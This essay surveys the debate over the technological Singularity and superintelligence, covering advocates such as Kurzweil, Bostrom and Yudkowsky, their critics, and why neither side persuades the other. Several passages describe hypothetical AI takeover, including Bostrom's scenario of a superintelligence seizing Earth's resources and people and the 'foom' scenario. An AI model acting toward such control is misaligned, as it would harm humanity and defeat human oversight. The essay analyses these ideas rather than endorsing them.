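# Skepticism toward claims about the Singularity and superintelligence, and why critics and advocates rarely persuade each other

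## The claims, the two sides, and what counts as a stalled dialogue

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control, usually because artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to improve itself. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Most accounts connect the two through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which each AI builds a better one.

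Advocates argue that superintelligence is likely enough and near enough to matter now. Some welcome it and others fear it. Critics doubt the claim, or doubt that it deserves the attention it gets. Some have responded with plain derision, as the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions noted in *The Singularity* (2012). The two sides have argued since the 1990s and rarely persuaded each other.

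### How the claims developed

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that writers still quote. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000. At least in 1965, he wanted this to happen, because he thought human survival depended on building the machine early.

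Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "Singularity" with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He meant a point past which existing models of the world stop working because something smarter than people is driving events. He thought it could come about through computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. Based largely on the steady growth of computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered human extinction a possible result, but did not think governments could prevent the Singularity, because any country that banned the research would lose the race to one that hadn't. Unlike most advocates, he also described what would happen if the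 Singularity never came. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and neither computers nor networks would ever "wake up".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, turned the idea into a timetable. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine converses well enough to pass for a human, by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), reconstructed how he reached 2045 for the Singularity itself:

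- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
- The world by then spends about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new hardware adds at least 10²⁶ computations per second. That is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains put together.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶, and each year's new hardware is worth a billion times all human brains.

Kurzweil puts the Singularity at the last step, but AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be a factor of a billion, or why matching the whole human race in the 2030s would not be disruptive enough. His calculation also covers only hardware. For software, he relied on a separate claim that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially too. He has not changed his dates, and *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes him repeating both.

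Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined superintelligence in 1997 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted on LessWrong). His book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned of its dangers. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, summarized the book's central thesis as the claim that a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The thesis rests largely on two premises. The first is that a superintelligence would have the means to bring the Earth's resources, including people, under its control. The second, Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", is that a system's intelligence is little guide to its goals, so a highly intelligent system would not necessarily be kind. The central thesis is weaker than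 its reputation, because it concerns what plausibly happens if an explosion occurs and nobody takes precautions, and it treats the explosion as only a serious possibility. In an interview with Noema, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom said that a sane humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build it safely.

### Four propositions that travel together

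These writers make at least four claims: that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, that it would arrive fast once AI reached roughly human level, and that it would be dangerous. People tend to accept or reject all four together, but a person can easily accept some and reject others without contradiction.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010). The first premise is that there will be AI at least equal to an average human. The second is that, if so, there will soon be AI smarter than any human. The third is that, if so, there will soon be AI as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and he exempted cases where a disaster or a deliberate ban intervenes. He found the argument persuasive, but wrote that he would be surprised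 to see human-level AI within thirty years, because the obstacle was software and nobody was close to finding the right algorithms. He put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. So in 2010 Chalmers accepted "possible", doubted "near", and thought "fast" quite reasonable, since the later steps might take only years. On danger, he considered both the end of poverty and the end of the human race possible. The AI results of 2025 and 2026 bear on his doubt about timing but not on the rest of his argument.

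The economist Robin Hanson disagrees with other advocates about speed. He had a long blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who is among the most alarmed of the advocates. Hanson later wrote in Overcoming Bias' *When Is "Soon"?* that both men thought machine intelligence was coming and would matter a great deal. Hanson rejected "foom", a scenario in which a single harmless-looking machine in a basement grows powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, he expected change to be very fast eventually, but more gradual and spread across many places. According to the same site, the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted a slow takeoff and still thought an intelligence explosion very likely.

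The case for speed rests on simple arithmetic, which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would stop the process well before speed became infinite. The argument's weak point is its assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling takes more than twice the work of the one before, the intervals get longer and there is no explosion.

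The speed of an intelligence explosion also depends on what has to improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. AI would probably automate the software loop first, and new versions of software take the least time to produce. The chip production loop requires building factories. Someone could therefore believe in an intelligence explosion and expect its speed to depend on how quickly factories can be built.

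The claim that superintelligence would be dangerous also needs its own argument. Kurzweil expected the Singularity to come soon and very rapidly, but he called it "neither utopian nor dystopian" and wrote mostly about what people would gain by merging with their machines. Conversely, a superintelligence that took fifty years to emerge could still have goals that were bad for people. A critic who shows that Kurzweil's date of 2045 rests on a shaky calculation weakens the claim that the Singularity is near, but barely affects Bostrom's argument about danger.

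### Who is on which side

Advocates include enthusiasts and alarmed people, who can sound like opponents but share the belief that an enormous change is coming. Kurzweil looks forward to it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in his 2026 essay *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, wants governments to stop the race as soon as possible.

Critics are more varied. One group thinks AI is overrated and calls language models "stochastic parrots" or "glorified autocomplete". Another expects AI to matter the way earlier technologies did, at a pace societies can absorb. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, calls these people "normalizers" and thinks they make up much of the group counted as AI optimists. They argue about AI as they argued about social media or cryptocurrency, with some worried about bias and others keen on start-ups, and he thinks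 most of them are fundamentally "superintelligence skeptics". A third group prioritizes existing harms, such as biased software in bank lending and hiring.

Haggstrom once hoped that people alarmed about superintelligence would ally with critics of AI's present harms, since both groups distrust the big AI companies and want regulation. He is now less confident, because the critics think AI is dangerous for being too stupid while the alarmed think it is becoming too smart, and he finds it hard to imagine them campaigning together. He belongs to the alarmed camp, though, and his remark that its rivals more often than not offer no arguments would be unfair if applied to critics in general.

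*Making AI Inevitable*, a paper by two Georgetown University political scientists, Fisher and Severini (2025), contains several of the critics' better arguments. It divides the field into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't believe it can or will. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only probable. Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully forecast the long run, while weak ones are willing to forecast it but think the transformationalists have the wrong model. Fisher and Severini deliberately ignore whether the change would be good or bad, so Kurzweil and Bostrom fall in the same camp.

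Fisher and Severini argue that the camps divide over three questions that are not really technical:

1. *Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it?* The philosopher John Searle and others have argued that minds depend on biology.
2. *What time frame suits a prediction about technology?* Kurzweil draws his curve from the Big Bang onwards. The economist Daron Acemoglu declined to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.
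3. *Will progress be exponential, steady or stagnant?* Fisher and Severini treat this as a contest between innovations and bottlenecks. If innovations outrun bottlenecks there is a Singularity, and if bottlenecks win there is stagnation. For the pessimistic side they cite an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every thirteen years.

The answers, they write, are not open to scientific proof. That seems right about the very long run but too strong about the rest. Chalmers avoids much of the question about biology by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, because a system that produces superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it has a mind. Forecasts based on a general view of history can also be shown to be wrong. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who thinks growth nearly always follows an S-curve and flattens out, fitted such a curve to internet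 adoption in 2005 and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had called his forecast notional, but the data still contradicted it.

### What counts as a stall

A dialogue has stalled if the participants' beliefs do not converge, if they do not agree on any test of their claims, or if they cannot state each other's case and so answer arguments that nobody made. A dialogue has not necessarily stalled just because the disagreement has lasted for decades.

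Convergence is the simplest to measure, by asking people for probabilities before and after. It is also the easiest to misread, because people can start with different priors, the probabilities they give a claim before weighing a particular piece of evidence. Suppose one person puts the chance of superintelligence by some date at 50 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. Both then see evidence five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Under standard probability theory, each should multiply their odds by five, which raises the first person's probability to about 83 per cent and the second's to about 5 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 49 percentage points to about 78. Evidence cannot change a prior of exactly zero. According to Gizmodo, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that evidence could in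 principle change his mind.

Many people take their prior from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. Deciding which events are similar is hard, and two real historical records can support opposite conclusions. A critic can count forecasts of thinking machines. Vinge conceded in 1993 that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, and Good's deadline of 2000 has since passed unmet. An advocate can instead count doublings of computer power, which kept happening.

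A shared test requires a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. Kurzweil and Modis have never agreed on one. Modis says that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they differ only about how long the curve will take to flatten. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so data from the rising stretch will not settle the dispute, and neither has to concede until the curve flattens or fails to. Kurzweil did have a shared test when he bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, because a bet needs terms that both parties accept, even if neither bettor has changed his mind.

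Most cruxes about superintelligence concern the future, so researchers often ask superforecasters to estimate how they will turn out. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, where questions usually resolve within months or a few years. The two sides can also disagree about how well that record predicts accuracy on questions about 2045 or 2100.

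Failure to state the other side's case is harder to quantify, but participants sometimes report it themselves. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* finds Yudkowsky's beliefs preposterous, but it also recalls that a 2008 video interview with him "didn't go well" and blames an assumption the interviewer had made.

The word "Singularity" makes such mistakes easy. In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supports his work, Yudkowsky complained that the word covers three schools, each with a modest claim and a strong one. Kurzweil's strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so one can date future inventions. Vinge's is that nobody can predict anything after smarter-than-human minds appear. Good's school, to which Yudkowsky belongs, expects a feedback loop to push progress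 beyond the old curves. Although the modest claims support one another, the strong ones conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099 contradicts both Vinge and Good. Yudkowsky wrote that outsiders mix the three together, or miss all of them and conclude that the Singularity is "geek religion". A critic who argues against "the Singularity" without saying which version is meant may have a sound argument against Kurzweil, but Yudkowsky will see it as an objection to a view he never held.

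## How scientists and journalists have reacted in print

Published reactions to claims about superintelligence range from careful argument to mockery, and many writers mix the two. These texts record people's objections and the other side's replies, but they cannot show how common each reaction is, because people with strong feelings write more than others. Selected examples can also make the press look either gullible or hostile. An essay in Fortune (2024) complained that the media very rarely challenge AI companies' exaggerations, while Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, complained that a leading journal and a leading newspaper were too dismissive of the danger. Both complaints rest on real articles. Finding out which kind of coverage is typical would require a random sample, with several readers classifying each article by the same rules.

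### Hofstadter's reluctant engagement

In 1999 Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec each published a book predicting that computers would surpass people intellectually and spiritually in the coming century. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, responded by organizing public discussions. He advertised one, held at Stanford in April 2000, in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. Its topic was whether spiritual robots would replace humanity by 2100. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, the speakers disagreed about when such machines would arrive and how dangerous self-replicating ones would be. John Koza, who invented genetic programming, thought that evolving the equivalent of a human mind would take far more computing power. Nobody on the panel doubted that intelligent machines were possible eventually. Hofstadter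 admitted that this was partly his own doing, since he had included no serious naysayers.

He also spoke at the Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006, right after Kurzweil. He used his own cartoons to attack Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds to computers, according to an audience member's account in steve.blog's *short attention span theater* (2006). Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?*, also written by an audience member, counted him among the "less hostile skeptics" and said his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion.

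Hofstadter criticized both futurists and mainstream scientists. Psybertron's *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot* paraphrases him as saying that the futurists lost credibility through their short timescales, their talk of immortality and their "hockey-stick" growth curves. Documenting the Coming Singularity (2010), a blog friendly to Kurzweil, quotes him as saying that the speakers at his symposia "didn't confront their own ideas". They wanted to go faster, and he heard nobody ask where they were going. But he also called many of Kurzweil's ideas impressive. In Psybertron's account, he complained that mainstream scientists did not take the core ideas seriously or find serious arguments against them, which partly explains why he kept taking part in the discussion.

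The future Kurzweil described also repelled Hofstadter. In a 2008 interview, quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he said he preferred a world where computers were "still very very stupid", and that Kurzweil's ideas would mean the end of human life if they came true.

Advances in AI eventually changed Douglas Hofstadter's mind, after years of sharing platforms with advocates had not. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023) transcribes an interview in which he said he had never seen a reason in principle why computers could not rival human intelligence, but had expected it to take hundreds of years. Then a program beat Garry Kasparov at chess, others beat some of the best Go players, and systems began to translate well and answer hard questions. He said his core beliefs were collapsing, and that part of him thought people would be eclipsed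 in five years and part of him thought twenty. In June 2025 he told the journalist John Horgan, in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that a Singularity was "very possible" and that he was very frightened. He had written an essay in about 1993 called "Who will be we, in 2493?", changed the year to 2093 a few years later, and was now wondering about 2033.

The same post also gives a reason for caution in using published texts as evidence of belief. Hofstadter had voiced his fears in private since at least 2014, while still publishing energetic and widely quoted criticism of language models. Someone who read only his articles would have thought him a confident critic throughout those years.

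### Jokes, with and without arguments

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote one of the better-argued early replies to Kurzweil, and it is full of jokes. If the Singularity ever arrives, Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, expects "frequent outages and terrible customer service". He then gives five reasons for not spending his life worrying about it:

- Researchers cannot yet answer much easier questions that they would probably have to answer first.
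- The further away a goal is, the likelier people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal.
- Other people are already saying what is worth saying about it.
- If civilizations tend to grow exponentially until they destroy themselves, most people who ever live will live shortly before the end. Nobody should be surprised to find themselves there, which is a check on optimism about a long and glorious future.
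- His own work in AI, which had taught him mostly how to make robots pass a ball, suggested a slog of "many more centuries or millennia" to human-level AI.

He gave the last figure only as the guess he would make at gunpoint, and AI progress in 2025 and 2026 makes it look much too long. The other four reasons do not depend on it.

He also rejected the idea that people could no more understand a superintelligence than dogs can understand people. In the theory of computation, very simple machines cannot do what a general-purpose computer can, but all machines past a certain threshold can simulate one another and differ only in speed. By analogy, a mind ten thousand times faster than a human one would make history that people could still follow, though only "in extreme slow motion", which might not reassure anyone living through it.

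Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that powered flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off. This objection works equally well against a forecast of centuries and a confident forecast of decades. Yudkowsky accepted this when he wrote that people in this position cannot predict the timing "one way or the other".

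Aaronson, himself a critic of Kurzweil, defended him against a commenter who compared him to someone seeing the Virgin Mary in a grilled-cheese sandwich. The commenter argued that exponential growth cannot produce a literal singularity because it takes infinitely long to reach infinity. Aaronson replied that Kurzweil also expects the timescale of successive bursts of growth to shrink exponentially, which could produce one. He thought the mathematical term was acceptable and that Kurzweil's mistake was being too optimistic about technology.

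Journalists who went to the early Singularity Summits tended to joke about them before reporting what was said. The correspondent for National Review called one Summit a "geekfest" and described the audience's iPhones and odd-colored socks. He also told doubters to read Kurzweil's sixty-page chapter of replies to critics before writing to him. Bailey (2007) covered the 2007 Summit for Reason magazine in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* and gave a good deal of space to a disagreement between Kurzweil and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Norvig pointed out that world economic output had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century and that life expectancy was not accelerating. Kurzweil replied that his claim was mainly about information technology. He added that output figures don't capture how much better products have become, which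 Bailey thought was an excellent point.

Ridicule is fair when readers can check the claim it targets. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, a reporter at an AI conference recalled that one of the speakers, the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, had predicted in 1965 that by 1985 machines would do any work a human can. The reporter suggested that a student could probably still earn a doctorate for a robot that loaded a dishwasher without breaking the crystal. That joke is about a dated prediction that failed, whereas the joke about socks is about who attends conferences and has no bearing on whether the Singularity is near.

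### Comparisons with religion and science fiction

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski combined ridicule with a diagnosis in a talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He began by breaking Bostrom's argument into six premises: thinking minds exist; brains are ordinary matter, so other matter could also think; many kinds of mind are possible, some of them perhaps much smarter than people; computers can still become much smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics; and it would want to improve itself, whatever its other goals. Cegłowski stated these clearly and called some of them easy to accept, then showed a slide headed "Conclusion: RAAAAAAR!"

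He admitted that the takeover story that followed was a caricature. He wanted to "vaccinate" his audience against the argument, according to a passage reprinted in (Roughly) Daily's *If everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains* (2023). He also raised substantive objections, including that intelligence is not a single quantity that someone can increase. Even someone as brilliant as Stephen Hawking, he argued, could not have talked a cat into a carrier. But people most often repeat the talk's comparison with religion.

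Cegłowski imagined people in funny robes knocking on your door to tell you that a UFO will land in two years. You can take what he called the inside view and weigh their arguments, and after an hour you may not have found a flaw. Or you can take the outside view, which ignores the content of the arguments and looks at their form and context. The visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in your experience tells you that this is a cult. Cegłowski sided with the outside view. He thought very smart people were especially open to conversion because they can follow a long chain of abstract reasoning to a preposterous conclusion and feel sure of it.

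The outside view, a kind of base rate, is a sensible defence for people who cannot judge an argument themselves, but its result depends on which group the believers belong to. Cegłowski opened the same talk with the physicists at Los Alamos who wondered whether an atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. The idea would have sounded mad to an outsider, but the physicists were right to do the calculation. Ten years earlier, a computer scientist signing as BJK had used the same story for a different purpose in *What about the Singularity?* (2006). He wrote that people in 2050 might laugh at fears of a Singularity as people now laugh at the Los Alamos worry, "but perhaps not". Cegłowski argued that the physicists understood the laws they were calculating with. Nobody has such laws for intelligence, which is a reason to distrust both confident predictions of disaster and confident reassurance.

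The people warning about superintelligence have also changed since 2016. By mid-2023 they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. Skeptics who judge the warnings only by who gives them should therefore revise their judgment.

The talk has kept circulating regardless. Boing Boing (2016) praised it when it first appeared and called the idea of apocalyptic AI "fundamentally evidence-free". In May 2023, Bjarnason (2023) reposted the line that belief in AI risk is "a form of religion" in *Superintelligence*, with the comment "Still accurate". In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) returned to the talk and quoted Cegłowski's remark that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". That remark was much closer to true in 2016, when there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

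Other writers compare the claims with science fiction. After Hinton's warnings in May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". Their advice is useful when someone describes a takeover in cinematic detail without explaining how it would happen. It is a weak reply to Hinton, because novelists also wrote about spaceflight before it happened, and readers can't judge whether an idea is true by where it first appeared.

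In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the literary scholar O'Sullivan (2025) compared the writings of Yudkowsky and his circle to medieval theology, "brilliant and intricate" but cut off from how engineers actually build AI. He granted that this abstract work had clarified questions about control and long-term risk that later informed policy. A more academic version of the religious comparison, The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (August 2026), uses the term "secular religion" for what connects today's promoters of AI with the eugenics movement. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wrote in 1904 that it should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future", meaning that it should guide politics and private life as religion had.

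These comparisons to religion are most useful as descriptions of how believers behave, for example if they respond to doubt with anger or move the predicted date each time it passes. They cannot show whether superintelligence is possible or near. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* argues that the idea of a perfected intelligence conspicuously resembles religious ideas about the end of the world, but that a real intelligence explosion would still be a cause for concern.

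### The charge of distraction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by prominent AI scientists. The signers wanted the risk of extinction from AI treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several critics replied in print that summer that talk of extinction takes attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

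Nature ended an editorial headed *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* by calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and contrasting them with serious discussion of "actual risks" and action to contain those. To call only the other risks "actual" is to assume that existential risk is not, which is the point in dispute. Price and Connelly, who quote both passages, object that the journal's editors could not have had the expertise to rule the risk out.

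A week later the Washington Post published a report on AI safety groups at universities, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). The reporter called AI takeover "a purely hypothetical risk" and cited critics who thought the claims were closer to religion than research. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, said the conversation had been "hijacked". She and other ethicists wanted attention to go to biased mortgage software and to AI models trained on artists' work without payment.

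Much of the article is about money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had spent nearly half a billion dollars developing talent to work on the problem, and its student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year. This is relevant because funding on that scale affects what students choose to study. The article also recounts a racist message Bostrom had written decades earlier, which reflects on his character but doesn't affect whether his argument about superintelligence is sound.

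Price and Connelly call the article dismissive, which is only partly fair. The reporter printed a reply from the foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine, who argued that biased software and rogue AI both stem from systems that do not behave as their programmers intended. The most prominent doubter in the piece is Paul Edwards, a Stanford scholar of nuclear war and climate change. He rejected the idea of an AI taking over the necessary computers ("Not happening") and expected humans to stay in the loop for another 20 or 30 years. But he also said that ChatGPT had convinced him there should be room to think about AI safety.

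O'Shaughnessy (2023) made the charge more strongly that September in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment. He conceded that governments could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but argued that in practice they have limited attention, money and political capital. He pointed to the voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies, which applied only to models more powerful than any then available and so largely did not cover products already on sale. He also cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told Congress that his proposed licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today", and so avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also worried that security forums such as the G7 would exclude the civil rights groups that know most about existing harms.

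O'Sullivan added later cases, including the American executive order on AI. He thought its strongest duties fell on very large models, while warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates still had inadequate protection. He also described the low-paid moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who view images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them.

Even the stronger version needs the premise that extinction is improbable. If superintelligence were likely to kill everyone within ten years, attention to it would hardly be a distraction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI scientists who replied in Noema to the extinction statement, argued for that premise. They considered three ways one species drives another extinct, which are competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment, and concluded that AI met the conditions for none of them. AI depends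 on people for power, chips and repairs, and would do so until every step from mining to chipmaking ran without human labour. People could intervene at each advance towards that point.

They also compared the case for priority with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the loss from being wrong is infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the worst imaginable outcome always comes first, however unlikely it is. They pointed out that people do not reason this way about asteroids, and spend relatively little on deflecting them. The comparison works only if the probability is tiny. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten has reason to worry even if the loss is finite, and most of the disagreement is about that probability.

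Richards and colleagues asked why people who believe in the danger do not stop all AI research. They suspected that most researchers would recoil from the idea, and inferred that those researchers do not really believe in the danger. Some advocates do accept the idea, however. Haggstrom, for example, wants governments to halt the race. Richards and colleagues concluded that some research on extinction from AI is worthwhile, but that the risk should not rank with nuclear war and pandemics. Another group of AI scientists took a similar position in *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, published in The Conversation, and called superhuman AI even more speculative than human-level AI.

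The usual reply to the charge of distraction is that people can worry about two things at once. In the full title of *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) write that these risks do not mean "We Shouldn't Talk About Present Harms Too". Individuals can worry about both, but it is less obvious that a parliament with limited time can deal with both. The charge of distraction is a claim about what people and governments would otherwise have done, and researchers can test at least part of it, as one later experiment on readers did. O'Shaughnessy's examples show companies steering discussion towards the future, but not that Congress would have passed a privacy law if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

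### The charge of marketing

A related accusation is that companies talk about superintelligence to sell AI. O'Sullivan writes, "And that is really what all this is about — profit." In his account, an executive who warns of extinction presents himself as humanity's indispensable guardian and suggests that his product is immensely powerful, which helps justify a valuation that ordinary earnings would not support. His best evidence is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candor. Staff whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days while board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that OpenAI put money ahead of its mission as soon as the two conflicted.

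The Fortune essay is about the same companies and the journalists who cover them. Its author thought reporters should have asked Altman why a board of directors, rather than the scientific community, would decide when AI had reached human level.

This suspicion is reasonable towards people who are selling something. A company's statement that its next model will be astonishing is weak evidence about the model, and a reporter who prints it without asking for a test helps the company promote it. But marketing doesn't explain the whole belief. O'Sullivan's own history of the idea begins with John von Neumann in the 1950s and Good in the 1960s, long before there were AI companies with shares to sell. Hofstadter had no product to promote when he became frightened. Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2016 that working on the risk brought little money or status, though he had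 family ties to the founders of Anthropic and the money certainly came later.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, also a critic of AI safety, complains in the Post's article that hyping these fears will slow the technology down. His complaint also complicates the profit-motive theory, because fear of superintelligence might raise some companies' valuations but also invite regulation that costs them money. A critic who relies on the profit motive has to say which effect is larger, and for whom. Even if a company does profit from warning about superintelligence, the warning could still be true.

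### How advocates dismiss their critics

Advocates also sometimes avoid answering their critics. In 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein asked Yudkowsky about critics who think AI progress is stalling well short of superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he "had to tell these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn". Cal Newport, a computer scientist and one of those critics, reports the exchange in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* and takes the remark to mean that only original believers may take part in the debate.

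In the comments, a safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models interpreted Yudkowsky differently. He thought Yudkowsky meant people who discovered AI recently and assume that language models are the only kind. They conclude that superintelligence is impossible if language models stall, while people who have followed AI for longer expect researchers to look for another method. On this reading, Yudkowsky at least had an argument, but he expressed it as a joke about age, and a listener who did not already know the argument would hear what Newport heard.

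In the same piece, Newport complained, fairly, that Yudkowsky explained at length why superintelligence would be deadly but never how anyone would build it. He compared this to giving a talk at a bioethics conference about fences for cloned tyrannosaurs. The commenter extended the comparison, writing that if thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a tyrannosaur, and the skeptics among them thought it would take fifteen years instead of five, a talk about fences would be a good idea. Newport also wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations, but that claim soon became outdated as models improved.

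Some advocates also attribute a critic's doubt to a flaw in the critic. Under the 2023 transcript of Hofstadter's interview, one commenter recalled wondering, at the time of Hofstadter's Summit talk, why he was not "getting with the program", and deciding that he was a "mysterian", someone who believes that nobody can ever understand the mind. Others in the thread pointed out that he had always thought the mind was physical, only very complicated. So at least one advocate had dismissed a critic who had gone to unusual trouble to take the subject seriously. Other commenters speculated that another well-known critic secretly shared their fears, and one wrote that if people "actually understood what was coming" nearly all of them would demand a ban, which implies that almost no informed person could disagree.

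This kind of dismissal can affect whom people talk to, and a group that avoids unsympathetic experts will hear fewer of their objections. When the student Gabriel Mukobi founded Stanford's AI alignment group in 2022, he wrote that it would avoid seeking out "unaligned AI professors". The Post reported that he was worried about the group's reputation in a field that some consider sketchy. In conversation Mukobi was more measured, and said he understood why some people found the movement cultish.

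*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorts critics' objections into types, compares them with other kinds of skepticism about science, looks for their root causes, and proposes ways to reduce skepticism among AI researchers. His longer 2023 survey with Vemir Ambartsoumean classifies the objections by the kind of mistaken thinking involved. Collecting the objections is useful, and some of them are mistaken, but classifying them by type of error assumes that the critics are wrong before anyone has answered them. The comparison with science denial is also strained, because people who deny climate change reject a vast body of measurements, while nobody has measured a superintelligence. Aaronson gave reasons for his doubts in 2008 and wanted others to be able to refute them. A reader with similar views will not be persuaded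 by a theory of why he holds them.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was more careful in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He judged that skepticism at the time was mostly honest intellectual debate, but worried that companies might later use it to avoid regulation, as the tobacco industry had used doubt about the harms of smoking. O'Sullivan makes the opposite accusation, that companies use belief in superintelligence to avoid regulation of what they sell now. Andreessen's complaints fit Baum's forecast, and Altman's testimony to Congress fits O'Sullivan's account. Companies can use either skepticism or belief, depending on which rules they want to avoid, and their lobbying records are better evidence than their stated opinions.

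In a second paper that year, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum argued that it is better to prevent false beliefs because they are hard to correct once they spread. He drew heavily on research into misinformation about global warming. His advice suits errors that anyone can look up, such as a false report of what Bostrom's book argues, but it works poorly for forecasts. In 2008, an advocate could have called Aaronson's "centuries or millennia" misinformation, and a critic could have said the same of Kurzweil's 2045, but neither would have had the facts to prove it.

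## Who has to prove what: priors, stakes and the burden of proof

Nobody can prove a forecast in advance, so each side tends to ask the other for proof. Critics hold that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that advocates haven't produced it. Advocates reply that when a mistake could kill everyone, the people who want to build superintelligence must show that it is safe. Both rules are reasonable, and a person can consistently accept both, because the critics' rule is about what to believe and the advocates' is about what to do while the outcome is still uncertain.

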